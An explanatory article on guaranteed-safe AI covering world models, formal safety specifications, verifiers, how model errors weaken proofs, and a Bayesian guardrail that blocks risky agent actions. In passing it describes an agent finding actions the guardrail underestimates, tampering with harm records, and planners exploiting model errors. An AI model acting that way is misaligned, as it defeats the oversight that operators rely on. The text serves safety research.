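# World models and safety specifications in guaranteed-safe AI

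## The three parts of a guaranteed-safe AI design

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, comparable to the failure rates that engineers state for a bridge or an aircraft. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They objected that developers mostly rely on testing, which can only find the failures testers look for. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

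Every guaranteed-safe AI design has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs change the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model. A verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. The resulting guarantee is always that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

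Most of the difficulty lies in getting the world model and the specification right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a finished proof, so nobody has to understand the proof or even the AI system. But no program can check in the same way that the model matches the real world, or that the specification captures what its writers intended. If the engineers of a warehouse robot leave forklifts out of their model, the proof is still valid, but the robot may drive into one.

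### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues attach a condition to each part. The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, which can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer given enough computation. The world model must cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much. This last condition is demanding, but the model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification, such as the stock market when the specification is about collisions in a warehouse.

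The formal version uses a set of actions A, a set of world states S and a set of observations O. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies, and M is the set of all world models.

- A policy π : (O × A)⋆ × O → Δ(A) takes the history of observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The policy is the AI system.
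- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] assigns one number to each pair of a policy and a world model.
- A verifier V_ψ : Π × M → P([0, 1]) computes that number, or a range in which it lies.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is then the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩, provided that V_ψ(π, m) falls inside some permissible set.

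For example, a wheeled robot might carry shelves through aisles where people also walk. Its observations are readings from a distance sensor, and its actions are speed commands. A state lists the positions and speeds of the robot and the people, and how slippery the floor is. For each state and command, the world model gives the possible states a tenth of a second later. The specification could be the highest probability that, during an eight-hour shift, the robot touches a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. If the operator accepts a probability of up to one in 100,000 and the verifier returns a range from zero to one in a million, the robot qualifies.

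Nothing here depends on how the policy works inside, so the policy can be an opaque neural network. The network may contain some representation of its surroundings, but this is not the world model in the definition. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, described the world model as conceptually separate from the AI system.

Dalrymple and colleagues limit a specification's score to the range from 0 to 1 so that a system can satisfy the specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. Much AI safety research instead describes desirable behaviour with a reward function, a score that the system tries to make as large as possible and that may have no upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues' specifications can also express properties that reward functions typically cannot, such as claims about what would have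 happened had the system acted differently.

### Outputs and outcomes

Some safety properties concern only a system's inputs and outputs. For example, the robot's software might always command full braking when the sensor reads less than two metres. An engineer can prove this from the control software alone, without a world model. However, the operator wants to know that the robot won't run into anybody, which is a property of outcomes.

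The robot can hit someone even if its software follows the braking rule exactly. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs one second and one metre to stop. A person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and the robot brakes the moment the sensor reads two metres. They collide after about 0.7 seconds, with the robot still moving at a little over half a metre per second. To prove that collisions don't happen, the engineer needs facts about the world, such as the braking rate and the walking speed.

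For the robot, the missing facts are few and measurable, but other applications can involve many more. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot. Whether its advice is harmful can depend on diverse facts about the world in complicated ways, so a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed model. They also want specifications to be able to mention things nobody observes directly, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, and they sketch a causal definition of harm as a starting point. The model has to represent everything the specification mentions, so a specification can't limit injuries if the model contains only shelves and floor tiles.

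### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would give if someone built it successfully.

| Level | World model | Warehouse illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | A controller trained by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
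| 2–3 | Probabilistic causal models, either machine-generated and tested against models that people made (2) or fully audited by human experts (3) | A readable program that relates load, floor and speed to braking distance |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning that they include every behaviour the detailed laws allow | Limits on braking distance derived from mechanics |
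| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The speed command never exceeds 2 metres per second" |

The lowest and highest levels of the scale both lack a world model. Level 5 ranks highest because its guarantee needs no assumption about the world, but very few useful claims meet that standard. For almost any action, one can imagine a world in which it does harm, so a claim that holds in every world will usually be about the machine rather than its effects. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to mix levels within one system, since level 5 might suit a sensor but nobody could model social phenomena that rigorously.

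Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7.

| Level | Safety specification | Warehouse illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | Nothing formal: no specification (0), the intuitions of human judges (1), or a natural-language rule that a black-box AI system interprets (2) | Supervisors watch the robot and rate it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | "Never exceed 0.3 metres per second within three metres of a person" |
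| 4–5 | Formal logic with neural networks that tie human concepts to physical states (4), or parts that AI systems write and people audit (5) | "Never block an escape route", where a neural network recognises escape routes |
| 6–7 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties (6), or a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts (7) | "Never cause an injury to anyone, by any route" |

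Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for applications such as robot collision avoidance and medical device software. Writing them becomes difficult when the system's tasks have no clear boundary and the specification has to include a word like "harm", which has disputed edge cases.

The corresponding scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee, and intermediate levels involve increasingly thorough testing. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof short enough for a person to read and check.

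### Kinds of uncertainty

Every world model will be inexact, so it has to represent what its builders don't know. Bayesian uncertainty is the kind that a single probability distribution can express. For example, a commuter whose train has been late on 10 of the last 200 mornings can reasonably put the chance of a delay tomorrow at about 5 per cent.

Uncertainty is Knightian when no single probability distribution can be justified. If a new company takes over the line tomorrow with new trains and staff, the commuter has no good basis for 5 per cent or any other exact figure.

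One way to represent such ignorance is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as possible. Suppose that on other lines the new company has run, between 2 and 10 per cent of trains were late. The commuter can then treat every probability from 0.02 to 0.10 as possible without choosing one. The definition allows for this because the world model m returns a set of distributions rather than a single one.

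In a nondeterministic model, the modeller lists what may happen without assigning probabilities. A cyclist coming up behind a car at a junction may not know whether it will turn left, turn right or go straight on, so she rides in a way that is safe in all three cases. Similarly, a proof about a nondeterministic model has to cover every listed behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, as a set of permitted behaviours, so that the proof doesn't depend on predicting what a person will do. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

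These modelling choices affect the final safety bound. Suppose the robot's engineers prove that on a dry floor it never hits anyone walking at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, but that on a wet patch it might. They know only that the chance of meeting a wet patch on a given trip is between 1 and 4 in 1,000, so the bound they can defend for the chance of a collision is 4 in 1,000 per trip. Treating every value in that range as equally likely would give 2.5 in 1,000, a lower figure that rests on an assumption the evidence doesn't support. But a more cautious model can also make the robot less useful. If the model allows for people sprinting at the robot, the only policy that passes may be one that barely moves.

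### Machine-written proofs since 2024

The verifier was once the obvious obstacle, and it is the part where progress since 2024 is easiest to measure. PutnamBench consists of 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, which systems must solve with proofs that a computer can check. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of January 2026, on which a system from 2024 had solved 7 problems and the best system 668. By the end of September 2026, several systems were reported to have solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Proofs about software have improved too. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard benchmark. Larger software is harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing and verifying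 whole code repositories, and the best agent fully solved 27 of 43 but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. All these proofs are about mathematics or code. Ammann concedes in *Safeguarded AI* that a direct proof of stability may not be tractable for a neural network that controls a power grid, and she hopes for learned certificates that are hard to find but easy to check.

As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining errors is in the statements people ask the machine to prove. Asher and colleagues worked on a machine-checked proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and the human interventions that mattered most were corrections to statements. One proposition contained a condition that can never hold, which made it trivially true. An AI agent proved it, and a newer model later caught the mistake. Ye and colleagues had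 their specifications reviewed by hand, but still found several errors in the specifications and reference code once they let agents submit formal proofs that something was wrong. Both projects dealt with subject matter that was already mathematics or code. A specification for a robot among people has to start from a much vaguer intention, and the robot's world model has to match a physical building, which a proof assistant cannot inspect.

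### The proponents and their plans

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) sets out this shared architecture, but its co-authors differ over how to fill it in, especially over where the world model should come from. Yoshua Bengio would have neural networks learn it from data by estimating how probable each candidate theory is. This could work in domains for which nobody has equations, but the networks would only approximate the probabilities, because calculating them exactly is usually infeasible. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to start from physics. They would prove simple sensors and chips correct down to the physical level, combine them into larger systems, and replace neural networks where possible with conventional code that is easier to verify. This would take an immense amount of computation. Sanjit Seshia's approach is closest to existing engineering practice. He models stated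 driving scenarios and writes a specification for the whole car, such as keeping a safe distance from pedestrians, because nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly.

Stuart Russell's agenda of "provably beneficial" AI emphasizes the specification more. In the related framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to keep learning from her. Christian Szegedy contributes mainly to proof. He proposes to translate the mathematical and computer science literature into formal language automatically and to train theorem provers on the result.

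David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists him as technical advisor and Ammann as programme director. Ammann wants human experts and AI agents to write models together in a common mathematical language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

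## How errors in the world model weaken a proof

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only to the extent of the model's fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match what happens for the quantities in the specification. No model of a physical environment is perfect, so engineers need to know how much of a guarantee still holds when the model is slightly wrong at every step.

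### How small errors add up

One common measure of a model's error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the model gives the warehouse robot a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping before it reaches a shelf, and the true chance is 99.94 per cent. If stopping and not stopping are the only outcomes, the distance is 0.0001.

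Now suppose the distance is at most e for every state and action, and that a simulated robot and a real one start in the same state and follow the same policy. At each step where their states match, we can pair their random outcomes so that both reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. Their states therefore match for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. While their states match, a collision happens to both or to neither. So the probability of a collision within n steps can differ between model and reality by at most 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most ne.

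Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this limit for any event whose outcome is decided within n steps. They also showed that no smaller limit holds in general. In their example, one system never fails and the second fails with probability e at each step, so the chance that the second has failed within n steps is exactly 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which equals the limit.

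Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most e per step, and a proof shows that a policy meets the specification for n steps in the model, we should be at least (1 − e)ⁿ confident that the policy does so in reality. This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error probability of 0.0001 per step, it is about 37 per cent after 10,000 steps. A robot that takes ten steps a second reaches that point in less than 17 minutes and takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift.

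| Error per step (e) | Confidence left after 10,000 steps | Confidence left after 288,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 75% |
| 0.00000001 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

With any fixed error above zero, the formula gives a vacuous bound if the period is long enough. A vacuous bound is true but too weak to be useful, such as "the probability of a collision is at most 1". *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) notes that, without a time limit, even two very similar models can differ greatly in their probability of ever reaching some state. A guarantee of this kind therefore needs a stated time limit.

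The formula gives the worst case, and the actual error is often smaller. Bian and Abate tested it on an invented weather model in which humidity varies continuously. They simplified humidity to 1,000 levels, which introduced an error of at most 0.001 per day. The formula put the maximum error over three days at 0.3 percentage points. The simplified model gave a 36.54 per cent chance of two rainy days in a row within that time, and the exact answer was 36.58 per cent, a difference of only 0.04 points. But they knew the actual error only because they could solve the full model exactly, which nobody can do for a warehouse.

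Bian and Abate also warn that a looser definition of closeness, which earlier researchers had used, gives almost no protection. In a warehouse version of their counterexample, there are 1,000 grades of floor from dry to icy, and the chance of skidding differs by only 0.001 between neighbouring grades. If the modeller keeps merging neighbours because they are similar, she ends up with a single category that includes both a floor on which the robot never skids and one on which it always does.

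### What it costs to measure the error

The obvious way to get a value for e in the formula is to compare the model's predictions with observations. If the model errs with probability e on each trial, the probability of no errors in N independent trials is (1 − e)ᴺ, which drops to 5 per cent when N is about 3/e. So after N error-free trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that e is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million error-free trials. Medical researchers use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* stresses that seeing no cases doesn't show that the risk is zero.

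The warehouse robot needs far more testing. Its operator accepts a collision probability of one in 100,000 per shift. Even if the proof used none of this allowance, the model's error would have to stay below about 1 in 29 billion per step. By the rule of three, showing this takes 86 billion error-free steps, or 274 years of continuous driving.

Other safety-critical machines have the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driving day and night, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion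 chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If it processes ten inputs a second, it can fail on no more than about 3 in a quadrillion of them. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

These calculations assume that each trial shows clearly whether something went wrong. A probabilistic prediction is harder to check. If the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of skidding, a single skid neither confirms nor refutes it. *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that learning an unknown distribution over k possible outcomes to within a distance e takes on the order of k/e² samples. For ten outcomes and an error of one in a million, that is roughly 10 trillion samples for just one action in one state.

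The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent. The 100,000 steps that the robot takes in one dry afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 100,000, because they share the same floor, lighting and staff. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's main software. They describe the independence of its successive decisions as "only approximate, at best". They also show the danger of coarse records that count the monitor's failures without distinguishing needless braking from a failure to brake. Even when analysts use such records cautiously, they can dangerously overestimate the monitor's reliability. When the monitor does brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct it in a simulation, so the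 evidence about the car depends on another model.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method in which strong prior confidence in a vehicle, based on knowledge from outside the testing, reduces the number of failure-free miles required to a feasible level. The paper adds that all the miles must come from the same software version.

That condition points to an advantage of world models. If the operator's only evidence is observation, a model saves no time at first, because showing a collision risk below one in 100,000 per shift by watching the robot directly takes 300,000 collision-free shifts, which is the same 274 years. But those shifts become much weaker evidence once a developer updates the robot's software. Measurements of the floor and the brakes remain valid, and engineers can combine them with mechanics or with data from other robots. However,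 a new policy may take the robot into situations that the old measurements didn't cover.

### Why a planner finds the errors

In the derivation above, e limits the error for every state and action. Test data usually provide only an average error, and a low average isn't enough for the proof. Suppose a log of ordinary driving contains a million commands and the model was wrong about 100 of them, all fast turns on the loading ramp, where the floor has less grip than in the model. The average error is 0.0001. If the operator then asks a planner for the quickest safe route, the planner sends the robot over the ramp, which is a harmless shortcut in the model, and the error affects every trip.

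This problem is known as model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns a model of its environment from data and then trains a policy inside it. *RENEW* (2026) describes how the policy exploits transitions that the model misestimates, earning high returns in simulation that don't carry over to the real environment. The paper proposes using preferences to correct these errors.

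*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but is worse in reality. The paper proves that if the planner can adjust its action probabilities continuously, any model that gives two policies equal scores when one is really better must also reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which every policy scores the same. This holds even if the planner considers only policies that are close to the best. The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, and it doesn't show that the reversals are large or that a planner will find them.

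The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let r be the largest margin of reversal that the designer tolerates. No larger reversal can occur if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps it takes into account, is shorter than √(r/e). With e = 0.0001 and r = 0.1, this limit is about 32 steps, or three seconds for the robot. Planning ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. The required accuracy grows with the square of the horizon because an early error can change the reward at every later step.

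Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that plans a short way ahead inside a learned model and replans after every step. In one test, which involved swinging a simulated two-link pendulum upright, the researchers compared the returns that the model predicted with those that the policy earned. The differences were quite small over three random seeds with ten episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon probably explains this and that replanning may also help, but it cautions that the learned models may be less accurate in its other environments. The result is encouraging for average performance but is weak evidence of safety, because even 30 flawless episodes would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

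### Proving safety for a set of models

One remedy is to make the planner pessimistic wherever data are scarce. For example, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions MOReL, a 2020 method that turns uncertain transitions into dead ends so that the planner tends to avoid them. A more general remedy is to prove safety for a whole set of models.

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A robust Markov decision process replaces each exact distribution with a credal set, which is a set of possible distributions. In the simplest version, an interval model, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The verifier then calculates the result for the worst probabilities within those limits.

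For example, a model of a robot might have two states, "working" and "collided", where the robot can't leave "collided". On each trip, the robot takes either a short route or a long one. The short route has a lower estimated risk, but the robot has rarely used it, so the range around that estimate is wide.

| Route | Estimated collision risk per trip | Range of risk per trip | Risk over 100 trips, from the estimate | Risk over 100 trips, worst case |
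| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 to 6 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Long | 2 in 10,000 | 1 to 3 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

A planner that relies on the estimates chooses the short route, and one that minimises the worst case chooses the long route. The 3.0 per cent bound holds even if the true risk changes from trip to trip, as long as the risk stays within its range. Minimising the worst case also makes it harder for the planner to exploit errors in the model, because a poorly tested shortcut has a wide range and therefore a bad worst case.

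When there are more than two possible next states, their probabilities still have to add up to one, so they can't all be at their worst at once. Suppose the robot may next be in a clear aisle (probability 0.90 to 0.98), have a near miss (0.01 to 0.09) or have a collision (0.001 to 0.004). The verifier starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.911, and assigns the remaining 0.089 to the worst outcomes first. Collision rises to its limit of 0.004 and near miss to 0.09, which leaves 0.906 for the clear aisle. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, gives an efficient algorithm for this step, so verifiers can handle much larger models.

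The operator still has to justify the ranges. To lower the long route's upper limit from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 trips without a collision. A realistic model also contains many ranges, and the planner will favour plans that look safe because a range is wrong. If the model has 1,000 ranges and each is correct with 95 per cent confidence, around 50 of them may be wrong. To be 99 per cent confident that all of them are correct, she needs about 99.999 per cent confidence in each. Wide ranges also don't cover outcomes that nobody thought of. In the survey's definition, a transition that doesn't exist has both limits at zero, so meeting a forklift that was left out of the model still has a probability of zero.

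### People who may do anything

Engineers may find it hard to defend even a range of probabilities for what people will do. If they model people nondeterministically instead, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, the robot has to be safe even when people do things that almost nobody would do.

Suppose a person may step out from behind a shelf one metre in front of the robot and come straight towards it. The specification forbids the robot from touching a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second, and the robot can slow by 2 metres per second each second. If people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot can approach the shelf at up to 1.2 metres per second and provably satisfy the specification. If they may run at 3 metres per second, the limit falls to 0.86, and if they may sprint at 10, it falls to 0.49. With no limit on the person's speed, the robot can't exceed 0.3 metres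 per second. A specification that forbade any contact would be impossible to satisfy, since a person could walk into a parked robot.

The problem is worse for a chatbot. If the world model allows that users might do anything in response to a message, then a disaster could follow any message, and no useful answer can be proved safe. A chatbot can meet a specification that compares outcomes with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but only by staying silent.

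Engineers can restore some usefulness by narrowing the list, for instance by assuming nobody in the building moves faster than 3 metres per second. This is again an empirical claim, with the same statistical difficulties as before, but it is easier to refute than a probability because a single observation of someone moving faster is enough. People also adapt to machines. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, in which case earlier test results may no longer apply. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. A policy based on a model of people's past behaviour can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. Similarly, measurements from before the robot's arrival may not describe how staff behave once they have learned that it always stops for them.

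### Chaos and short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that chaotic dynamics make a sufficiently accurate world model impossible even in principle. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error one-thousandth of the tolerable limit would reach that limit in about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would add only another 20 days.

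Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. If a robot drops a box of ball bearings, nobody can calculate where each one will stop, because tiny differences in the first bounce change every later bounce, but the energy of the fall limits how far any of them can roll. A forecaster can't name the rainy days of next July, but she can estimate how many there will be. A specification that mentions only such limits or averages may be provable over a long period, while one that depends on the exact course of events is provable only while the errors stay small.

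Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where prediction is poor. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but may weaken it so much that it guarantees nothing. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if a system can do this, people can build sufficiently accurate models too. This second argument is less convincing because an AI system can observe the results of its actions and correct its mistakes, and it needs to find only one route that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route in advance.

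Engineers can also use feedback, which removes the need for long forecasts for some specifications. They can prove that whenever the robot has enough room to stop, its controller will choose an action that leaves it enough room a tenth of a second later, without predicting where everybody will be in eight hours. If this holds for every behaviour the model allows, then by induction a robot that starts with enough room will have it for the whole shift. Errors in predicted positions don't build up, because the sensor takes a new reading at each step. The proof still depends on the real world staying within the allowed behaviours, and if it leaves them with probability e per step, the factor (1 − e)ⁿ applies again. This method also needs a safety condition that the engineers can check at every step. The distance to the nearest person is easy to check, but nobody has a comparable measurement for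 whether a chatbot's advice will harm its user a year later.

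## Learning the world model with Bayesian inference

When nobody has equations for something, such as the effects of a chatbot's advice, Yoshua Bengio wants a computer to learn the world model from data by weighing rival theories. The computer would then block an action if its probability of causing harm is too high under a plausible theory.

A theory's posterior is its probability given the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the theory's prior (its probability before the data) times its likelihood (the probability of the data if the theory is true). Suppose one theory of the warehouse's loading ramp gives the robot a 1 per cent chance of skidding on each trip, and a rival theory gives 2 per cent. Each skid doubles the odds in favour of the rival, and each trip without a skid lowers them by about 1 per cent.

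The theories need to be causal because the computer has to predict the effects of actions. If the robot's logs show more near misses on trips when it sounded its horn, the horn may be startling people, or the robot may sound it more often in crowded aisles. Both theories fit the logs, but only the first implies that silencing the horn would prevent near misses.

### A guardrail separate from the agent

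In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) separate the system that builds theories from the agent that acts. The agent proposes an action, and a guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, then rejects the action if the bound is above a threshold. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the theories and their posteriors form the world model, the absence of harm is the specification, and the calculation of the bound is the verifier. The guardrail checks each action during operation because nobody can check every possible input beforehand.

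The agent can be an ordinary neural network. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says the guardrail can in principle be used with any agent, however it was built. But a capable agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, and Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

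The paper treats harm as an event H that either happens or doesn't. Developers need a process that generates data about harm, but they don't have to write a formula for H. The paper leaves the question of how to build this process to future work.

### The bound for independent data

The first result rests on these assumptions:

- The set of theories is finite or countably infinite, and no two theories are the same probability distribution over observations.
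- The true theory, τ*, is in the set and has a prior above zero.
- The observations are independent draws from τ*.
- The observations lie in a complete separable metric space, and every theory has a density relative to one common measure. Both conditions hold automatically if the list of possible observations is finite.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior probability of the true theory τ* tends to 1, so τ* is the most probable theory from some number of observations N onward. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm that theory τ gives for a proposed action. The guardrail finds the theory τ̃ that maximizes the product of posterior probability and h(τ). From N observations onward, h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the true risk is no higher than the risk according to τ̃.

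The proof takes one line:

P(τ* | D) h(τ*) ≤ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≤ P(τ* | D) h(τ̃)

The first step holds because τ̃ has the largest product, and the second because τ* has the largest posterior. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives the result.

The claim that τ* eventually has the largest posterior comes from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob. If the true theory is drawn from the prior, the posterior converges on it, except for a set of theories whose total prior is zero. In a countable set, no theory with a prior above zero can be an exception. This argument fails when the theories form a continuum, such as one theory for every possible friction coefficient, because each theory may then have a prior of zero.

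The paper doesn't say how large N is, and an operator can't tell whether she has reached it. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory over a given rival grows on average by a fixed amount, the relative entropy between the two. If the robot really skids on 1 per cent of trips, it takes about 2,200 trips on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the theory that it skids on 2 per cent. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the rival theory gives 2 in 10,000, it takes about 225,000 trips. The posterior therefore settles most slowly for rare harms.

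### The bound for dependent data

A robot's data aren't independent, since each action affects what it observes next. The second result drops the independence assumption. A theory is now a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and two theories may be identical. The set of theories must still be countable and contain the truth with a prior above zero. The technical conditions are similar, except that the observation space must also be a Radon space, as any countable set is.

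The posterior probability of the true hypothesis no longer has to approach 1. However, the paper proves that, for any δ above zero, this posterior has at least a 1 − δ probability of never falling below δ times the hypothesis's prior probability.

To see why, let p*(z) be the probability that the true theory assigns to a new observation z, and let p̄(z) be the average of the probabilities that all the theories assign to z, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the true theory by p*(z)/p̄(z), so the reciprocal of that posterior is multiplied by p̄(z)/p*(z). Since z occurs with probability p*(z), the average of this factor is at most the sum of p̄(z) over all z, which is 1. The reciprocal is therefore never expected to increase from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most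 δ.

The guardrail can then shortlist theories by ranking them by posterior and keeping each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist. This follows from the previous result because the combined posterior never exceeds 1. In that case, the highest harm probability that any shortlisted theory assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true one, for every action and at every time.

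A weaker bound holds without a shortlist. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δP(τ*).

A shortlist also helps when the agent might tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. Both make the same predictions while the recorder works, so no amount of data from that period can show which is correct. With a small enough α, the shortlist is very likely to keep both. If the correct theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

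### Caution against usefulness

Suppose the robot proposes an unfamiliar shortcut on which it might drop its load. Three theories started with equal priors and now have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Under these theories, the shortcut's probabilities of harm are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.9 respectively. The posterior-weighted average is 0.0009 + 0.0045 + 0.009 = 0.0144. The third theory contributes the largest product, so the first result's rule gives 0.9. If the operator accepts a risk of up to 6 per cent, the robot may take the shortcut under the average but not under the first result's rule.

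| Rule | Harm estimate | Decision at a 6 per cent limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over theories | 1.44% | Allow |
| Shortlist, 95% confidence (α = 0.016) | 5% | Allow |
| Weaker bound, 95% confidence | 54% | Block |
| Shortlist, 99% confidence (α = 0.003) | 90% | Block |
| Theory with the largest product | 90% | Block |
| Weaker bound, 99% confidence | 270%, so vacuous | Block |

Requiring 99 rather than 95 per cent confidence adds the third theory to the shortlist and raises the estimate from 5 to 90 per cent.

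If the posteriors are right, the average is the correct risk over many such decisions, and a guardrail that blocks them all prevents a lot of useful work. But in the one case in a hundred where the third theory is true, the robot will probably drop its load. The operator can accept that risk for a crate of towels, but not for irreversible harm.

A single harmless trip would reduce the third theory's posterior to about 0.001. The second theory, with a harm probability of 0.05, would then have the largest product. However, the cautious guardrail blocks that trip, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

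### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The agent has ten options, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An option's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each actual reward varies around this average with a variance of 1. The program draws new features and a new hidden list at random for each episode.

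Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent tends to choose options with a high expected reward. If a reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best option, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Pursuing reward therefore leads the agent towards harm. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

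For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that used the true theory. It kept deaths near zero when the threshold for rejecting an action was low enough, but deaths were frequent at a threshold of 0.1, since a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 choices makes an explosion 93 per cent likely. A guardrail that used the average over theories had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that used the true theory.

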